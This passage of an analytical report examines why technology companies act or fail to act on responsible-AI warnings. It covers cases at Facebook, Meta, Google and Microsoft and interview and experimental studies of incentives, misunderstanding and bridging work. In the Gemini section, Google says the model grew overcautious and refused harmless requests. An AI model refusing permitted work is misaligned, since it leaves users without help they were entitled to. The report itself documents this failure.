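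Other employees had known for years that the recommendations could do harm. In 2016 a company researcher reported that Facebook's own tools accounted for 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups. Two years later a task force proposed ways to reduce polarisation and acknowledged that some of them were "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of them. These findings reached managers, but the managers had strong reasons not to act on them. Engineers discarded a new model if it reduced engagement (likes, comments and shares) too much, and Facebook tied pay incentives to engagement and growth.

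The clearest dispute over words concerned what "fair" meant for software that detects misinformation. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance, a fair detector could flag more conservative posts than liberal ones if conservatives posted more misinformation, or more liberal posts if liberals did. Public policy staff under Joel Kaplan thought a fair detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that the policy staff had blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. They wanted the difference in its effect on conservatives and liberals removed before launch, which the researcher thought would have made the detector useless.

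Suppose two groups of users each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false in the first group and 50 in the second. A detector that catches 80 percent of false posts, and never flags a true one, will flag 80 posts from the first group and 40 from the second. It passes the Responsible AI team's test because it catches the same share of false posts from each group. It fails the policy team's test because it flags twice as many posts from the first group. To pass that test, it would have to let through 40 more false posts from the first group or flag 40 true ones from the second. The hiring tool in an earlier section involved a similar conflict between equalised odds and equal selection rates.

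Policy staff may not have been misreading a shared definition of fairness. Kaplan's team began its reviews after Republicans complained of bias in 2016, before the Responsible AI team wrote its guidance, and Facebook didn't require anyone to follow that guidance. The former researcher thought colleagues often invoked fairness as a convenient way to keep things as they were.

A more charitable reading is also possible, because people have to decide which posts are false. A detector that wrongly flagged true posts from conservatives would produce the same gap as one that correctly caught more of their false posts. Comparing the detector's error rates for each group would have helped to show which had happened.

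Kaplan's spokesman denied any pattern of blocking such work and said the press had mischaracterised individual incidents. He would not comment on the record about changes to misinformation models. Facebook also denied that it worked on bias to protect its growth. Hao's account of the blocked detector relies on one former researcher, and her magazine corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used the Responsible AI team's fairness tool.

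Internal documents that became public later in 2021 support part of her account. They include the data scientist's presentation on launch vetoes, discussed in the first section. Facebook disputed the presentation's claims. An outsider can't tell from these documents alone how many of the team's objections prevailed or how many were justified.

Later documents show a similar conflict with revenue. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces reports from 2025 on fraudulent advertising at Meta. According to one internal document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

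In late 2024 another team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19 percent to 9 percent. The team measured the problem in money, which commercial colleagues were unlikely to misunderstand. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. An internal document linked a pause in the team's work to a "follow-up" from Zuckerberg. Meta said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to close.

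### Google's image generator

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Gemini had inaccurately put people of various ethnicities into historical scenes, and often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want that, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model became too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that Google had not intended either result, and promised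 extensive testing before the feature returned.

This account describes a fault in the product but not how the company missed it. Raghavan doesn't say which functions set the goal, whether testers tried historical requests or who approved the launch. Any claim that silos caused the failure is therefore speculation. For example, someone may have given engineers the goal "show a range of people" without saying when it should not apply, much as engineers had to guess which groups and measures the sample policy in the previous section covered. A historian or a content policy specialist might have spotted the problem quickly, but an engineer could also have spotted it.

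Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong. If Google's culture were to blame, the problem would be almost the opposite of a silo, because people in different functions would have thought so alike that nobody questioned the goal. Haste could also explain what happened, but we can't tell from the short time between launch and pause how long Google had tested the feature.

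Google's test records would probably settle much of this. If testers tried requests for historical pictures and reported the bad results, either their report did not reach the people in charge or those people overruled it. If nobody tried such requests, the main fault was the choice of tests.

### Microsoft's retreat from emotion recognition

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw several tools from Azure Face, its service for software developers to analyse pictures of faces. They included a tool that labelled expressions with one of eight terms, such as anger, contempt or happiness, and others that guessed age and gender. Microsoft closed the tools to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

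Staff in several functions had doubts before the announcement. In *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, a paper by Microsoft researchers and outside collaborators, Lovejoy, McDuff and colleagues (2021) warned that many users did not know the limitations of such tools. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that Microsoft had been reviewing the science behind emotion recognition since at least 2021.

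Sarah Bird, a product manager in Microsoft's Azure AI unit, gave three reasons for concern about emotion recognition: it raised privacy problems, experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and the link between a facial expression and a feeling did not hold reliably across regions, groups of people and uses. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer and the company's chief responsible AI officer, gave very similar reasons in the main announcement (Microsoft, 2022). Companies coordinate what they say in public, so this agreement is weak evidence about the discussions beforehand. Neither statement says who first proposed withdrawing emotion recognition or whether sales staff resisted the decision.

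Microsoft linked the decision to its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook described in the first section. The Standard requires a team to show that its system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. This gave researchers, lawyers and product managers a common question that they could answer without agreeing on what an emotion is, and the lack of an agreed definition counted against the product.

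However, Microsoft kept the withdrawn capabilities for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app for people with impaired sight. A group of academics pointed out in the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face. They considered Microsoft's promise to "carefully analyze" its other emotion-recognition systems much weaker.

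Microsoft may also have lost little by dropping its face analysis tools. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested that companies might be abandoning such tools partly because they had little commercial value, and predicted that firms would be slower to give up targeted advertising. Microsoft could not say how many people used the tools, according to *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), a New York Times report carried by Jordan News. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States were also considering limits on such technology, so Microsoft might have had to change the service anyway.

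A decision at Google suggests that low value doesn't fully explain such refusals. In October 2020, about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers at Google's cloud business voted unanimously against building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. The group thought a system that learned from past lending would risk repeating discrimination. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021), Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Still, Google was giving up possible future sales, which is easier than giving up income a sales team already counts on.

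Microsoft's staff did not always catch problems in time. In 2020 an outside study found that Microsoft's speech recognition software got 27 percent of words wrong for black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. The company admitted that its testing before release had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak, and hired a linguist afterwards. Its emotion tool also had customers by the time the company decided to withdraw it.

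### Comparing the five

| Case | What staff knew beforehand | Who decided | What followed | Main rivals to a silo explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Testers thought the model felt off; researchers were studying related problems | No one named; the head of ChatGPT oversaw the update | Rollback within days; a promise to let behaviour problems block launches | More trust in user metrics than in testers; an unexpected effect of combined changes |
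| Meta, 2025 | The rules were explicit, but nobody has said who read them closely | Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved them | Removal of the passages on children after Reuters asked | Careless approval; a deliberate choice |
| Facebook, to 2021 | Researchers had linked recommendations to extremism and polarisation | Zuckerberg set the team's priority; public policy staff reportedly blocked a detector | Fairness tests remained largely optional | Growth targets; political pressure |
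| Google, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | A pause; a promise of more testing | Technical error; haste; a shared blind spot |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Researchers doubted that faces reliably reveal emotions | No individual named; the company acted after an internal review | Withdrawal from one service over a year | Little revenue at stake; expected regulation |

None of the four failures clearly came from a silo keeping a finding from decision-makers. OpenAI's decision-makers heard about the testers' doubts. Facebook's policy staff objected to the misinformation detector because they knew what it did. At Meta, several functions approved the same document. The closest matches are OpenAI's research on emotional reliance, which hadn't reached the company's release tests, and Facebook's recommendation systems, which Quiñonero believed were another team's responsibility.

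Silos are probably more common than public cases suggest, however. Journalists depend on sources who know that somebody ignored a warning. If a finding never leaves a data scientist's notes, the people who approved the launch have nothing to leak, and the company may honestly describe the result as a technical error. Google's failure could have happened that way, but outsiders would struggle to tell.

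Meta and Microsoft both involved several functions, with very different results. One likely reason is that they asked their staff different questions. Microsoft's staff had to judge whether a tool did what it was supposed to do, and a doubtful answer counted against the tool. It is unclear from the approvals listed in Meta's document what the approvers had to check. They could have signed because they had read every example, or only because they saw no problem for their own department.

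OpenAI and Microsoft are more closely comparable because at both companies specialists had doubts about a product that people were willing to use. Microsoft's product team needed evidence that the tool was valid, whereas at OpenAI the testers' impressions had to outweigh the update's good user numbers. ChatGPT was also central to OpenAI's business, while Microsoft's emotion tool was a small part of a much larger company, and Microsoft spent at least several months on its review. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. A better test would be a later ChatGPT update with good user numbers and uneasy testers, now that OpenAI has promised to treat such doubts as grounds for blocking a launch.

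## Is the cause misunderstanding, or incentives and authority?

When a company ignores a warning about one of its products, either the people in charge didn't understand it or they understood it and had reasons to carry on. These two explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update looks more like the second, and Meta's approval of its chatbot rules could be either.

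The misunderstanding explanation is that most staff would act on a serious harm if they understood it, but that departments differ so much in training and terms that warnings often lose their meaning between them. If both premises are true, training and shared terms should largely solve the problem.

The explanation from incentives and authority is that staff mostly do what their company rewards, companies reward launches and revenue more than avoided harm, and the people who look for harms usually can't overrule the people who run launches. If so, a launch will go ahead on schedule even when everyone understands the warning about it. This conflict of interests is Carlile's pragmatic boundary at the scale of a whole company.

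The two make different predictions about what would happen if something changed.

| Change | If misunderstanding is the main cause | If incentives and authority are |
|---|---|---|
| Most staff learn about fairness and safety risks | Teams fix many more problems | Teams fix a few more, mainly cheap ones |
| An RAI practitioner restates a warning in the product manager's own terms | The manager usually acts on it | The manager acts on it if the launch date is safe |
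| Executives tie pay to fairness results | Little improvement, because staff still don't know what to fix | A large improvement |

### What practitioners blame

Three interview studies mostly support incentives and authority as the cause. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Most were "ethics owners", staff whose job is to get ethics into the work of the whole company, though they aren't solely responsible for it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, including lawyers, engineers, policy staff and product managers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people in or close to the technology industry, of whom 21 had worked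 on responsible AI and four worked in machine learning without that focus.

Ali and colleagues found three main obstacles, the first of which was the product launch. People on product teams were mostly friendly, and many said they wanted to help, but they resisted when a recommendation threatened the schedule. One former employee of a large company recalled that nobody was antagonistic, but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch. Product managers also controlled the money and staff time for jobs such as relabelling a dataset. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. If misunderstanding were the main problem, teams would probably argue more about whether the harm was real and less about the timetable.

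The second obstacle was metrics, the numbers by which companies judge teams and individuals. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving its product alone would lose it more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company kept favouring engagement. Rakova and colleagues heard similar complaints from staff who had to express their work in clicks, new users or customer losses. Eleven of their 26 interviewees did RAI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs, and some volunteers didn't know how to mention it in their performance reviews. One of the ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot; such savings are hard to measure.

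The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation. Technology companies often reorganise their teams to change direction quickly. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out what his predecessors had learned or avoid repeating their projects. RAI staff who lacked formal power relied on personal relationships to get anything done, and each reorganisation could break these. This obstacle fits both explanations, since a reorganisation destroys both knowledge and influence.

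Metcalf and colleagues put more weight on shared beliefs than on pay. They described three in the technology industry: that talented people deserve their influence and can handle any task, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. The first belief affects whose judgement counts. Companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which left engineers free to dismiss it. An engineer who dismisses a harm may be sincere and understand the software well but know little about the people it affects. More training might help, but so would giving other people a say in whether a harm is realistic.

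### Evidence of misunderstanding in the same studies

The interviews also include real misunderstandings. Some product teams assumed that any step to improve fairness would make their models less accurate. One of Ali's interviewees, who worked in trust and safety, often encountered this fear but hadn't found that his team's suggestions made models worse. If he was right, those teams were resisting suggestions that mostly wouldn't have harmed their models, and better information could have changed their minds.

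Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six people are far too few to estimate how common this is, but a manager who doesn't know a team exists can't weigh its advice against a launch date.

Rakova and colleagues noticed that people in each function described responsible AI in their own way. Project managers talked about product life cycles and industry trends, and lawyers about "comprehensive pillars" and governance guidelines. Metcalf's interviewees struggled to say how their own companies defined ethics, or which part of the company should be responsible for it.

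Some of the testimony fits both explanations. A data scientist told Rakova and colleagues about ethical concerns that led to no action, and blamed poor communication between managers and the RAI team as well as people who "weren't open for scrutinization". A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, but academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may not have known about the criticism, or he may have had good reasons not to look into it, and an outsider can't tell which from one interview.

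### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues explain their findings through decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally declares and what its staff do day to day. The idea comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders. Daily work can then continue much as before, because the people who wrote the policies rarely see that work. For example, a school principal may announce a new teaching method but seldom visit classrooms to check whether teachers use it.

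Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff don't follow the policy. A company might require an impact assessment for its hiring tool, but the product team never writes one. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but it does little to achieve its stated purpose. The team might write an assessment for every product without any product changing as a result.

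Bromley and Powell expected the second form to become more common, because demands for openness make it embarrassing for an organisation to ignore its own rules. They thought it especially likely where results are hard to measure and where staff champion a cause from outside the organisation, both of which are true of responsible AI.

The review by Deng and colleagues suggests that something like this is happening. Early studies often found that company principles had little to do with engineers' daily work. Recent ones describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and cross-functional oversight boards, so the gap between policy and practice has probably narrowed. But practitioners also say that shortages of time and staff turn documentation and fairness tests into box-ticking, meaning that the procedures are followed without serving their purpose.

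Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A company can publish principles because the public expects them, hire sincere people to apply them, and still promote product managers for launches. Decoupling therefore fits the incentives explanation. But policies that engineers can't interpret would produce the same gap between principles and practice, so finding decoupling doesn't show which explanation is right. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition weakens ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft even where that oversight formally exists, but he relies on public documents, which seldom show why a manager overruled a colleague.

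### Did priorities change as awareness rose?

The 161 studies in the 2026 review allow a rough test of the first prediction in the table. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, knowledge and attitudes, which people often confuse. Awareness means recognising that RAI issues exist and matter to the organisation. Knowledge means having the skills to deal with them. Attitudes are how much people value RAI against competing aims, such as speed or accuracy.

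Awareness of responsible AI rose clearly between 2019 and 2025. Studies up to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no such issues. In recent studies, people outside RAI roles can usually explain why the subject matters. The most convincing evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most of the other evidence compares different groups at different times, so some of the apparent change may come from who took part.

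Priorities seem to have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies don't prioritise RAI work over other AI development. Leaders often resist proposals that would cost money or delay a launch. Two recent studies found that work on explaining models gained support once customers visibly wanted it. These findings are roughly what the incentives explanation predicts, although a customer's request also gives managers information they may not have had.

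Misunderstanding could still be the cause, though, because the review found a similar number of studies, more than 120, reporting that even people assigned to RAI work often lack the skills for it. Awareness rose, but knowledge apparently didn't rise enough. A lawyer may know that fairness matters and still be unable to read a table of error rates. Someone who blames misunderstanding can reasonably reply that nobody has yet tried giving people the knowledge they need.

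The two findings also overlap. If at least 121 of the 161 studies report each problem, at least 81 (121 + 121 − 161), or just over half, must report both people who lacked the skills and companies that gave the work lower priority.

Low priority and a lack of expertise could each cause the other. Deng and colleagues found that managers often direct hiring towards product and model development, which leaves RAI teams short of specialists. But a manager who doesn't understand what a fairness test can reveal also has little reason to fund one.

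### Why the studies can't divide the blame

Counting studies shows how often researchers hear about a problem, but not how much damage it does. A study with a dozen participants counts the same as a survey of 1,000. Researchers also read one another's work and may ask about obstacles that are already well known. Deng and colleagues have all published studies that met the review's criteria, which helps them know the field closely but also means they are partly reviewing their own work. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, so they are also partly reviewing their own industry.

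The methods are a more serious limit. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee can report that a manager kept a launch date despite a warning, but nobody in the interview knows what the manager would have done with a clearer warning and the same date, or with the same warning and a later date. Working out how much each cause contributed would require both comparisons.

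The choice of interviewees may also bias the answer. Most studies draw on engineers, RAI specialists and designers, and Deng and colleagues call for more research on product managers, lawyers, policy staff and executives. People whose advice a company rejected may find it easier to blame the company's priorities than their own explanation of the problem. Managers might say the advice was unclear, but researchers seldom interview them. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who declined might have reported more serious problems than those who took part, or less serious ones.

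The review's participants are also mostly Western, and only nine of its 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Several studies of Asian practitioners found that people with technical training were enthusiastic about progress and played down RAI, often in companies that valued innovation above ethics. Incentives and beliefs could therefore combine differently in Asia. The review also contains little on the companies that build the most advanced models. Participants in the more recent *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) again describe workplaces that reward speed and measurable results over ethical reflection. Their accounts add support for the incentives explanation, but like the earlier evidence, they are testimony.

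A randomised experiment can do better. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write software that predicted people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. They divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The first received training data that did not properly represent the population.
- The second received representative data.
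- The third received the poor data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the poor data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem.

Within each group, they also varied the rewards for good performance.

The guide is the closest thing here to a test of clear communication, and its results were mixed. Engineers who understood it reduced bias. But most didn't understand it, and their software performed worse than that of engineers who had received only the reminder, so plain language wasn't enough. The reminder improved accuracy, mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The guide may also not explain the reduction in bias among engineers who understood it. Cowgill and colleagues assigned the guide at random but couldn't assign understanding, so those engineers may simply have been better engineers.

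Representative data reduced bias the most, and about a third of that reduction came from its effect on the engineers' behaviour. Engineers who had good data, and so the means to do the job well, worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives.

About 80 percent of the engineers were students doing the task as graded homework for a university course, and the rest were freelancers. Nobody had to delay a launch or contradict a manager, so the experiment can't test the part of the argument about authority.

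Even a perfect experiment inside a company might not yield a percentage for each cause. Suppose a company has 400 product teams, each with a known fairness problem, and divides them at random into four groups of 100. Ten teams fix the problem without any help, 20 with clearer terms alone, 20 with better incentives alone, and 70 with both. The two remedies together add 60 fixes. Clearer terms account for 10 of those if the company introduces them first, but 50 if it introduces better incentives first. The numbers are invented, but the split will depend on the order whenever each remedy works better with the other.

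### When a vague word saves money

When a term has several meanings, a team under commercial pressure can choose the one that is easiest to satisfy. Suppose an RAI practitioner calls the hiring tool unfair because its selection-rate ratio is 0.73. A product manager who would otherwise miss a launch date can answer that the tool is fair because it meets equalised odds, even if the manager fully understands the objection.

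If the company had already defined "fair" for this product as a ratio of at least 0.80, the manager would have to delay the launch or ask someone senior for an exception. A definition makes the choice harder to hide, though it doesn't change what the manager wants. A manager who expects to be worse off under a strict definition still has an incentive to argue for a loose one, so the company needs someone with authority to settle the wording.

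A social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies told Ali and colleagues that neither the law nor the research was clear about what fairness required, so it was hard to argue that the company "need to do XYZ". A manager can turn down such a proposal without rejecting fairness. Engineers who tried out fairness toolkits also often found no clear answer when they asked whether to meet a threshold of 80 percent or 85 percent. Some probably wanted guidance and others the lowest acceptable figure, but the question alone would not distinguish them.

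RAI practitioners also use vague language for their own purposes. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because the words were loaded. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product, which everyone could support. This probably works well when a fairer product is also better by the team's own measures. But if a fix made the hiring tool less accurate, for example, she would have to argue for fairness explicitly.

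Ambiguity can even strengthen the people who raise concerns. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on company privacy staff, who gained power and autonomy when outside expectations were broad, because companies relied on their judgement about what to do. Most of the RAI practitioners in the interview studies faced similarly unclear expectations but lacked that standing, so the product team could usually decide what an ambiguous word meant.

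## Can translators and shared documents close the gap?

Companies use shared documents and people who translate between colleagues to help their departments work together. Both can improve conversations, but their effect on product safety is harder to establish because most studies don't track what happens after those conversations.

### Bridging work

Bridging work means translating, explaining and aligning goals between functions, often outside one's job description. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*, through 17 interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. Most were data scientists, user-experience (UX) specialists, product managers or engineers. None had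 a listed role in law, public policy or sales, so the findings apply best to work between engineering and product teams.

Participants said that colleagues judged fairness differently. Technical staff tended to use model-focused evaluation, examining a model's outputs for errors. Product managers and UX specialists tended to use user-focused evaluation, which starts from the biases and harms that users notice, but they often couldn't turn customers' worries into a test. With the hiring tool, a data scientist might report equal error rates for men and women while a UX researcher learns that recruiters distrust anyone the tool ranks low, and neither has the other's evidence.

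One product manager turned some of the team's regular all-hands meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team discussed how the model could fail, including its false positive and false negative rates, and what each failure would mean for users. For every step in building the model, product staff supplied a fairness requirement and engineers supplied a guideline for implementing it. A UX specialist ran similar sessions and sketched frameworks while colleagues talked, to show them how their separate evaluations were connected. The specialist said that people finally understood each other's goals and started using similar terms.

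The product manager's version looks more useful because, besides a better discussion, it produced a requirement and a way to meet it. Engineers in the earlier field studies rarely received either. But both accounts come from the people who ran the meetings, and their colleagues might have remembered the meetings differently. Nobody compared the products with those of teams that held no such meetings.

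Some participants, a data scientist and several UX researchers, built a glossary that explained equalised odds and demographic parity through situations from their company's healthcare services. Suppose a tool flags patients for a follow-up appointment. Demographic parity would require it to flag equal shares of men and women. A nurse can see straight away that this would be an odd goal for a disease that is much more common in men, but might not see it from a formula.

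There is some experimental evidence for introducing a shared vocabulary early. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, cite a study of planning sessions in which people who saw a list of sustainability terms produced more concrete sustainability requirements than a control group. They suggest doing the same for responsible AI, for instance by dividing fairness into gender, ethnic and professional fairness and giving each a section in a requirements document. A written requirement is closer to a product than a good conversation is, but a team can still drop it when time runs short. A glossary also can't resolve a conflict between fairness tests that no tool can pass together.

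Other bridging work was closer to teaching. A product manager annotated the company's fairness guidelines with examples from the team's product, which detects the sentiment of a text. UX specialists and a product manager organised hackathons because engineers already liked the format. One UX specialist borrowed a deck of cards with a hundred questions about ethics and product design, and found that it led to constructive arguments about what would be fair to whom. At a small consulting firm, a machine learning engineer who kept getting the same questions wrote a crash course on fairness, which later became standard training for new staff.

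### Piggybacking

Where a company gave fairness work little support, some participants attached it to something the company already took seriously. Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking. A data scientist at a large company had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. Its privacy team had a ten-question form that every product team had to complete before launching an AI feature, and a teammate suggested adding fairness questions to it. Product teams didn't need persuading to fill in the form, and people from other teams began to say that they wanted to work on fairness too.

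This tactic probably had the best chance of any in the study of affecting products, because it made fairness questions part of a condition for launch. However, its only known effect was to change what teams had to write down. A privacy reviewer may not recognise a worrying answer about selection rates. Privacy and fairness can also conflict, since privacy staff usually want the company to hold less personal data, while a fairness test may need data on race and sex. The data scientist wanted the company to explore such trade-offs properly, and doubted that it could keep relying on the privacy team. Everyone who mentioned this tactic worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a small company may have no privacy process to add fairness questions to.

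Participants also made use of engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored features from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that came without an analysis of fairness or explainability. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager explained. But a team can earn a good score of this kind by doing an analysis, whatever it finds. The hiring tool could score well even with a selection-rate ratio of 0.73, as long as someone had calculated the ratio.

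Several people who used numbers this way didn't entirely trust them. One product manager called quantitative data a "trick to communicate", and another said that the figures from fairness toolkits were often inaccurate stand-ins for real harm. These figures are particularly bad at capturing representational harms, in which a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. Some participants' colleagues had never heard of such harms and wouldn't have learned about them from a report containing only percentages.

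Bridging the gap also takes time that companies rarely count. The engineer who wrote the crash course did so in her spare time and sometimes had to revise it heavily more than once a week to keep up with research. Most participants' annual evaluations did not cover fairness work. Colleagues often expected fairness work to be a one-off. When a UX specialist scheduled another workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. The engineer who wrote the course, a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness mattered, but was frustrated when others avoided responsibility for it. A company that depends on a few volunteers to translate between teams can lose that help when one of them changes jobs.

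### Staff who think it doesn't apply to them

People who volunteer for a study of fairness work tend to care about fairness already. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) concentrated on people who don't, whom they call non-champions. Their term "champions" covers both formally appointed staff and anyone who promotes RAI from personal conviction.

The researchers first spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training, and coached data scientists in person, but this had little effect. In the project meetings that governance staff had been able to join, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its responsible AI assessment after the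 work was over, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

Nahar and colleagues suspected that staff had read so much about race and gender bias that they thought RAI meant nothing else. So they built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories" about a person's own project. The stories had to be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and varied. In one, maintenance scheduling software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because the lift gets little use, and it breaks down while the only employee who needs it is inside.

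They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of them non-champions, who looked for possible harms from their own projects. Everyone first filled in part of an impact assessment without stories, then another part with either sticky stories or plain ones that a language model had written from a single instruction. The table gives the averages.

| Group | Minutes on first task, no stories | Minutes on second task, with stories | Harms listed in second task | New categories of harm in second task |
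|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The sticky stories kept people working for longer and drew their attention to new kinds of harm. They don't seem to have made people quicker at finding harms, since both groups listed roughly one every six or seven minutes in the second task. Some of the new kinds of harm may have come straight from the stories, which covered a wide range by design. One participant had dismissed RAI as irrelevant to software that writes code, but by the end he accepted that his tool might serve people badly if their code wasn't in English.

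This is better evidence than an interview, because the researchers assigned the stories at random and counted what people did. But listing more harms on a form does not by itself make a product safer. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants to ask what they had changed, and nine replied. All six from the sticky group reported changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three from the plain group described a specific change to a product. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers.

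The system picks the most severe stories, but severe harms aren't necessarily likely. A team that focuses on a dramatic accident may overlook a duller, more common harm, such as the hiring tool rejecting 200 qualified applicants. Some participants found a story far-fetched, and the sticky stories scored slightly lower for relevance than the plain ones.

### What champions can and can't do

The champions in Microsoft's workflow act for a central team, but many people promote RAI without that role. In *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI. Eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, which is close to a champion's role, and eight advocated for responsible AI when the subject came up in their ordinary work. Sixteen of the 22 worked at one large technology company, as did two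 of the researchers.

Advocates were most useful when a general rule had to be applied to a particular product. One preferred to spend an afternoon writing a page for a specific team, because pointing the team to company-wide guidance only produced more questions. Another told product staff that their decision not to run AI on confidential emails was already an RAI measure, so they could see other RAI work as similar to what they already did. Advocates also prepared short slide decks that managers could take into meetings the advocates would not attend. One showed executives a table of 50 gaps, all marked red, with the staff and time needed to close them.

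They often succeeded by avoiding the vocabulary of their own field. Some dropped the term "RAI" with product teams and talked about good design or users' trust. Another noticed that people would rather argue against a "harms modelling" workshop than do the task, so instead asked them to imagine three things going wrong in a year's time and how they might prevent them. This suggests that having no shared vocabulary is sometimes more useful than having one. But a team that never hears the term may not recognise the next problem without the advocate's help.

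Company policy gave advocates some authority because a product that missed the minimum standard could not ship. Many still avoided citing policy when persuasion might work. One compared policy to a hammer, which a sensible person first uses to tap a nail into place.

Advocates can't give themselves time, money or staff. Leaders at several advocates' companies praised RAI but didn't include it in the goals they used to judge employees. One advocate worked hard on a business case for an executive, who took it as an accusation that the company's technology was racist. Repeated refusals wore advocates down, and some became choosier about whom they tried to help. One decided to work mainly with colleagues who already cared. That is an understandable way to avoid exhaustion, but it leaves out the people Nahar and colleagues were trying to reach.

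Duran and colleagues identified 14 strategies for talking to coworkers but did not test which ones worked. The accounts of the advocates they studied show how people can get a concern heard. A company could measure how much champions improve products by appointing them to some teams at random and comparing how many known problems each team fixes before launch.

### Documents that mean different things to different people

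A document can reach more people than a champion can, and it doesn't depend on one person's energy. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object in 1989, in a study of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley. Professional biologists there relied on amateur collectors and trappers, who had their own reasons for taking part. Collectors followed a standard method for recording each specimen and where they had found it. The biologists could use these records in their research without the collectors needing to share their theories.

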